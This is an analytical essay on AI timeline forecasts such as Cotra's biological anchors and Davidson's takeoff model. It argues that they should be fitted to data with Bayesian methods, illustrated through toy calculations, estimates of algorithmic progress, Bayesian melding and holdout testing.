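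In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reader takes this defense furthest, arguing that the framework assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks data rather than computation will hold AI back can still use it by entering a very high training requirement and a trend for data gathering. The reader compares Cotra's model to the models climate scientists use and concludes that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation of it.

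The comparison with climate models works against the argument, because climate scientists check their models against past temperatures. A framework flexible enough to express nearly any opinion makes no prediction until someone enters their assumptions, so observations can only test it with those assumptions included. That would be a reason to fit each reader's version to the data. A website could do this by letting readers enter their own priors and applying the same likelihood to all of them.

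The toy model's optimist, who centered the training requirement on 10²⁸ FLOP, would gain the most. The site would show her that the milestone's absence had already ruled out 40% of her prior, something a forward simulation doesn't show. The site can fit the model to data and stay transparent as long as it displays the prior and the posterior side by side.

Fitting a model to data does conflict with how people use a site's interactive controls. Suppose software efficiency has grown by 30% a year and research effort by 20%, which makes the return to research r = 1.5. A user who thinks effort grew by 40% should lower r to 0.75, because keeping it at 1.5 would imply that efficiency grew by 60%. A forward model lets her change either number alone, but a fitted model has to adjust one when she changes the other, which may baffle a beginner. The site would also have to repeat the fit after every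 change or store many fits in advance. These are good reasons to offer a simple forward version, but they don't explain why the authors' own headline forecasts came from one.

Cotra's other purpose may explain that better. In her interview with Filan, she said that Open Philanthropy cared most about whether transformative AI had a serious chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. The organization had suspected since 2016 that the probability by 2036 was at least 10%, and was already acting on that assumption. Her forecast reached 10% in 2031, so fitting the model to data would have changed the answer only if it delayed the curve by more than five years. Her priors were so wide that the observations available in 2020 were unlikely to do that. This would have been a sensible reason for not fitting the model, though she never gave it.

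Cotra also called the question "persuasion relevant", because a good argument would help bring other people on board. Fitting a model to data serves that purpose better than propagating priors. Open Philanthropy could act on its own priors, but a skeptic has no reason to share them. A skeptic who accepts the likelihood, however, has to update in the same direction. There is also a risk of bias when an organization suspects the answer in advance and judgment sets most of the inputs, because a modeler can drift toward the expected result without noticing. Nothing shows that Cotra did, and her report lowered some people's probability of very early AI, but a likelihood would have made such drift easier for outsiders to detect.

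### One team per model

The RAND review of April 2026 concluded that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested either the biological anchors model or Davidson's. In most sciences, an outside group would eventually have rerun such models and compared them with the available data. Sarma and colleagues say that single teams or individuals build the influential forecasting models, in a field with few competitors and little money for checking. They recommend independent replication, rival models with different structures, and teams assigned to find the conditions under which a forecast fails. They also want institutions independent of the AI companies to compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in, which is close to asking for the models to be fitted to data.

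GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers report catching invented citations and overstated claims in the drafts. They thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for their feedback but say the review is not systematic, so its statement about replication is an informed impression, not the result of a documented search.

Individuals have tested these models. One critic rewrote part of Davidson's code, and titotal ran the AI 2027 model backward two months after its release. Both found real problems, which suggests that more organized checking would find others. Outsiders can check a model most easily against past data, so the shortage of outsiders probably removed one of the main pressures to fit models to that data. This connection is not made in the review.

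### Telling habit apart from lack of data

If habit were the main cause, the same people and organizations should avoid fitting models to data no matter what they study, but if the main cause were a lack of data, they should fit their models when someone has measured what they are modeling. Six of the works discussed so far allow a rough comparison.

| Work | Main quantity | Had anyone measured it? | Fitted as a whole? |
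|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 2020 | World product | Yes | Yes, by maximum likelihood |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training requirement | No | One rough update |
| Davidson, 2021 | Yearly chance of AGI | Only as years without it | Yes, by Bayes' rule |
| Davidson, 2023 | Length of takeoff | No | Partly |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025 | Time horizon, in the simpler model | Yes | No |
| Moss, 2026 | Time horizon | Yes | Yes |

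The first four works all came from Open Philanthropy. Roodman fitted his model there in the same year that Cotra ran hers forward without fitting it, so the organization had the skills to fit one. Davidson applied Bayes' rule throughout one report and only in part two years later, so he also knew how to use it. In both comparisons, the modelers fitted when the quantity had a record to fit to. Six works are a small sample, and people choose their topics. Roodman, for example, has written widely used econometric software and may have been drawn to a question that suited it.

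Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast is the exception and the best evidence for habit. They had METR's measurements, and they could have run their simpler model backward without new software and without conflicting with its purpose. The AI Futures Project did compare its next model with the past. Between the two models, the group had received a good deal of criticism and METR had published more measurements, so either could have prompted the change.

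It is similarly unclear whether new data or better tools led to Moss's analysis. Stan had existed for years by then, while METR's measurements were recent, which favors data as the cause. But AI coding tools had also become much better, and Moss used them to choose the priors. These tools make a likelihood quicker to program, but no easier to justify. A modeler who publishes a forecast of time horizons today has public data, mature software and an AI assistant to write the code. If she still only runs the model forward, habit is a much more likely explanation than it was for Cotra in 2020.

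A more direct method would be to ask the modelers whether they considered fitting their models to data and what stopped them. At least one did consider it. *Pseudocode for the model*, a public working note on a later takeoff model, lists "Fit to Epoch curves?" among its unfinished ideas, with no answer beside it.

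## What would Bayesian fitting change?

So far the toy model has used almost no data. Its priors put the training requirement R at 10³⁴ FLOP, give or take 4 OOM, and growth g at 0.5 ± 0.2 OOM a year, for a central date of 2040. Suppose researchers measure how fast effective compute has grown since 2020 and get 1.0 ± 0.1 OOM a year. The inverse variances add, as before:

1/σ² = 1/0.2² + 1/0.1² = 125, so σ ≈ 0.09

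The measurement counts four times as much as the prior, so the new center for g is

(25 × 0.5 + 100 × 1.0) / 125 = 0.9

At that rate, the largest run grows by the 10 OOM needed to reach the central requirement in 11 years, and the central date moves from 2040 to 2031. Uncertainty about g now contributes a standard deviation of 1.1 years to the date, down from 8. Uncertainty about R contributes 4.4 years, also less than before, because each OOM takes less time. But R's share of the variance rises from half to about 94%.

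Faster growth also makes the milestone's absence more informative. At the faster rate, the largest run reaches 10²⁹·⁴ FLOP in 2026, so the absence rules out requirements below that level. These had 12.5% of the prior probability, compared with only 4% ruled out when g was 0.5. Removing them raises the mean of log₁₀ R from 34 to 34.9 and moves the central date to 2032.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance by 2030 |
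|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward run | 2029 | 2040 | 2065 | 13% |
| After both updates | 2028 | 2032 | 2038 | 32% |

The fit moved the median by eight years and cut the range from 36 years to 10. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from a judgment about R, so modelers with different priors on R get different dates from the same data. The next table gives the central date for three such modelers, whose priors each have a standard deviation of 4 OOM.

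| Center of the prior on R | Forward run | After measuring growth | After also noting the milestone's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 | 2024 | 2029 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2040 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 2052 | 2038 | 2038 |

Fitting narrows the gap between the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts from 24 years to 9. They now agree about growth, and the optimist has ruled out her lowest values for the requirement, R. They have learned nothing else about R.

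### Which inputs missed?

The invented measurement is close to what happened. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it grew about 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude).

Their forecasts for spending and the price of computation were fairly accurate. They made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, which Epoch AI later put at about 200%, or a threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

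Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to present ones. It cites a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model that gives AGI in 2030, but that recalculation changed two things and includes a breakdown of how much each contributed.

| Settings in Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
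| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is an average over several scenarios. Updating on measured growth alone accounts for about half of the shift in the date. The AI Futures Project reported a larger effect for the same kind of update, so that share is uncertain.

The lower training requirement rests on a judgment that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That figure comes from a range of 1 to 10%, which the recalculation's author found hard to ground in evidence. Combining it with Davidson's guess about the distance from 1% to 100% of tasks lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This is the update on an easier milestone done by hand, and it also depends on the guessed distance.

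Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, on a different weakness. Cotra had estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 OOM less efficient than the brain, give or take 1 OOM, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. (Her net adjustment was 1 OOM, since she also expected some savings.) Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020, and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

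That conflicts with another part of her model. If algorithmic progress halves the training requirement every two to three years, as she assumed, it reduces the requirement by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude in 20 years. An estimate of the state of algorithms in 2020 should reflect that progress, but an estimate based on comparisons with kidneys can't.

Nobody knows how large the resulting error is. By her formula, if a transformative model needed a tenth of the computation per second she thought it did, the training requirement would fall by about 1.8 OOM. Measuring the growth of effective compute can't reveal such an error, because the error is in the starting level, not the growth rate. To find it, a modeler would need evidence on how much human work an AI system of known size can do.

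### How fast do algorithms improve?

Even the threefold figure is less solid than the toy measurement of 1.0 ± 0.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how the efficiency gain is usually defined. On a plot of capability against training compute, a better algorithm shifts the curve left, so that developers reach the same capability with less compute. The gain is the size of that shift. If the old and new curves are not parallel, however, the gain depends on the capability level at which it is measured.

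Astral Codex Ten uses this to explain Cotra's error. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already found most of the savings on the easy ones. Cotra's main source measured progress on matching a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy task.

Several more recent estimates for language models agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists a halving time of 8 months from Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate on the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

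MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less training compute than any model before them. The canonical estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a factor of three a year. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while MIRI also counts gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one.

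The last column below shows how long effective compute would take to grow by the toy model's 10 orders of magnitude if physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, as it recently has.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to cover 10 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.2 to 1.4-fold | 14 to 16 |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 10 |
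| Amodei | 4-fold | 9 |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16 to 60-fold | 4 to 6 |

The catch-up rate may be the wrong rate for forecasting the frontier, since matching an existing system is easier than building the first one. But choosing among these rows is a judgment, and the choice moves the date more than the statistical error within any row does. If the toy modeler allows for this by widening the measurement error from 0.1 to 0.3, g ends up at 0.65 and the central date is 2035 instead of 2031.

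### Would a fit in 2020 have caught the error?

Cotra's sources in 2020 all showed slower progress than the threefold annual gain. Image classifiers had a halving time of about 16 months, and software for linear programming, a standard optimization problem, had one of about 13 months over two decades. Paul Christiano, one of her advisors, summarized a 2013 study of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even the shortest of these halving times, 13 months, is equivalent to only a 1.9-fold gain a year.

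If she had used the 16 months without lengthening them, she would have closed about 30% of the gap between her assumption and the threefold gain. A joint fit to the same data would have given about the same result, and might even have done harm by putting a narrow interval around a rate measured on the wrong task.

A careful fit in 2020 could have widened the forecast. To write a likelihood, the forecaster would have had to state how far progress on image classifiers might differ, in either direction, from progress toward a transformative model. That difference would then have become an uncertain input instead of the single value her model used, and the chance of early arrival would have risen.

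Repeating the fit every year would have helped more, even if no single measurement were precise. Suppose each year's measurement of growth has a standard error of 0.4 OOM, as in the earlier example, and the measurements average 1.0. The toy model's central date then moves from 2040 to 2037 after one year, 2035 after two and 2033 after five.

Real evidence was arriving at about that pace. By December 2022 Epoch AI had estimated from historical data that compute requirements halved every 9 months. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Cotra herself moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, but she attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversations, and less to events.

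Asking other people for their judgments didn't fix the problem either. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, could then replace several of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' answers.

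| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090. The superforecasters were closer to the truth on algorithms, though their question concerned only image classifiers. By July 2023, when Hadshar published the comparison, Epoch AI's cost estimate for an existing training run already exceeded their 2024 spending forecast. Updating the model on data could have corrected the spending input within a year.

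### Weighting the runs that already exist

The cheap alternative to a full fit, weighting stored runs by their likelihood, needs only one formula. If run k used the inputs θₖ, its weight is

wₖ = p(y | θₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | θⱼ)

and the forecast is the weighted distribution of arrival dates. The code of the simulator doesn't change, and it doesn't matter how complicated the model is. The modeler only needs to have stored what each run implies for the quantities that people have measured.

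Each of four runs of the toy model gets a score of exp(−(g − 1)² / (2 × 0.1²)) from the measurement of growth, or zero if the run's date has passed.

| Requirement | g | Arrival | Score | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 0.3 | 2043 | 0.00000000002 | 0% |
| 10³³ | 0.8 | 2031 | 0.14 | 18% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.9 | 2024 | 0 | 0% |
| 10³⁶ | 0.9 | 2033 | 0.61 | 82% |

Bayesian fitting reweights whole runs, so it updates every input, including those nobody measured. If Davidson's simulation had discarded all the inputs from each impossible run, it would have updated the training requirement too.

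The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as precise as the weighted ones. With the toy measurement, 10,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 650, which drops below 600 after the modeler deletes the dates that have passed. That is enough to estimate a median but rather few for a 1% tail. If the effective sample size falls to a few dozen, the modeler should run the simulator again with inputs drawn from the region where the weights are highest.

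### Priors on inputs and outputs

Timeline modelers usually have opinions about a model's output as well as its inputs. Davidson adjusted his simulated takeoff by eye, and Lifland chose a later date for the Automated Coder than his simulation produced. Both changed the output but not the inputs, so their final forecasts no longer follow from their stated priors.

Poole and Raftery (2000), in *Inference for deterministic simulation models*, developed Bayesian melding to address this problem in a more tractable setting, models of whale populations. These models start with the number of whales before commercial hunting, subtract the recorded catches and add natural growth. Biologists have priors for the inputs, such as the growth rate, and a separate prior for an output, the number of whales alive today. Running a model on the input priors gives a second distribution for that output, which generally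 differs from the biologists' prior.

An earlier method, Bayesian synthesis, multiplied the two priors together wherever the inputs and outputs were consistent with the model. It turned out to be incoherent, because the answer depended on how the modeler expressed the output. The toy model can reproduce this fault. If the gap is fixed at 10 OOM, the wait is 10/g years, and the modeler can have one prior on g and another on the wait. Restating the second prior in terms of 1/wait, the share of the gap closed each year, leaves her beliefs unchanged but multiplies the density by the square of the wait. The wait is 20 years if g is 0.5 and 10 years if g is 1.0, so in the combined prior the odds of 0.5 against 1.0 rise fourfold. Mathematicians call this the Borel paradox.

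Melding avoids it by combining the priors in one place. Let φ be the output, q₁(φ) the distribution that the forward run implies for it, and q₂(φ) the direct opinion. With equal weights, the melded prior on the output is

q(φ) ∝ √(q₁(φ) × q₂(φ))

and each simulated run gets a weight of √(q₂(φ) / q₁(φ)), multiplied by the likelihood of any data. Changing the units multiplies q₁ and q₂ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

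For example, the superforecasters' inputs imply about a 35% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly about transformative AI by then, they gave a median of 3.75%. Melding the two as if they described the same event gives about 13%, and each run that reaches the milestone by 2070 gets about a quarter of the weight of a run that doesn't. This shifts the inputs toward higher requirements and slower growth. Melding would be questionable here because Hadshar thinks the superforecasters are unlikely to accept the assumptions of Cotra's model.

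Melding makes a modeler's beliefs consistent but adds no evidence, and the modeler must also judge how much weight to give each prior. It also suits only some adjustments. If Lifland's date is later because he distrusts the simulation's inputs, melding should revise those inputs. But if he is allowing for something the simulation omits, such as a shortage of training data, revising the inputs to match his date would distort them.

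### How a fit can mislead

The most common mistake would be to count data twice. Suppose the toy modeler chose her prior of 0.9 ± 0.09 after seeing the growth measurement. Updating on the measurement again gives 0.94 ± 0.07, as if researchers had measured growth twice. The date hardly moves, but its range becomes too narrow. Repeating a sharp cutoff does no damage because the first pass already removed everything it excludes, but repeating a gradual one removes too much probability. Cotra's adjustment halved the probability of a 10²⁵ FLOP requirement, and a second pass would leave a quarter of the original.

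Old forecasts are useful here because we know when their priors were set. Nobody can have tuned Cotra's 2020 distributions to measurements from 2021 onward, so a modeler can update them on those measurements without using the same data twice. The new data sources can still overlap with each other. MIRI uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so treating the two organizations' results as independent would count any error in those estimates twice.

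A wrong model can also produce a precise answer. In the toy fit, the measurement was 2.2 standard deviations from what the prior predicted, yet the result was narrower than either. The formula for combining bell curves gives the same width whether or not they agree. A modeler who sees such a conflict should check whether the prior was too narrow or the measurement biased before accepting ± 0.09. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction*, a paper on calibrating simulators with scant data, closely follows Kennedy and O'Hagan, whose equation includes a term for the gap between model and world. Leaving that term out means assuming that the model is exactly right.

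The toy model assumes, for example, that growth stays constant. If growth halved in 2030 because companies could no longer raise spending as fast, the central date would be about two years later, and the date for a requirement of 10⁴⁰ FLOP about eight years later. Measurements made before 2026 would not show this slowdown coming. A model that allows for random breaks in growth would at least give a wider range of dates.

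The prior also determines the far tail. Cotra kept 10% for the possibility that none of her anchors would suffice. Adding the same 10% to the toy model, as a chance that the milestone won't arrive this century at any affordable amount of compute, moves the 90th percentile of the fitted forecast from 2038 to some time after 2100. Growth measurements don't change that probability, and the milestone's absence so far raises it only slightly, to 11%. As with the singularity date in Moss's analysis, the result is essentially an assumption that someone put into the model.

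### Testing the gain on data held back

Modelers can test whether fitting improves forecasts. They could take the 2020 priors, fit them to data up to 2023, and predict measurements from 2024 onward. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the measured values, which penalizes forecasts that are centered on the wrong value or wider than necessary.

In the toy model, suppose that a new measurement, also with an error of 0.1, puts growth at 1.0 again. The fitted version gave that result about 15 times the density that the forward run did. But if growth drops back to 0.5, the forward run's density is about 50 times higher than the fitted version's, because its wide prior was centered there. One good result would therefore prove little, and modelers should repeat the test with several cutoff years. They should also compare the takeoff model with a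 straight trend line, to check whether its dozens of inputs improve its predictions.

Such a test would score a model only on predictions that the data can check. Versions of the toy model with R centered on 10²⁸ and on 10⁴⁰ FLOP would tie, because they predict the same growth for next year. To tell them apart, researchers would need the model to predict how much work AI can do at a given level of effective compute. The 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model did this. In its central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Researchers could check those shares if they first agreed on how to count the tasks.
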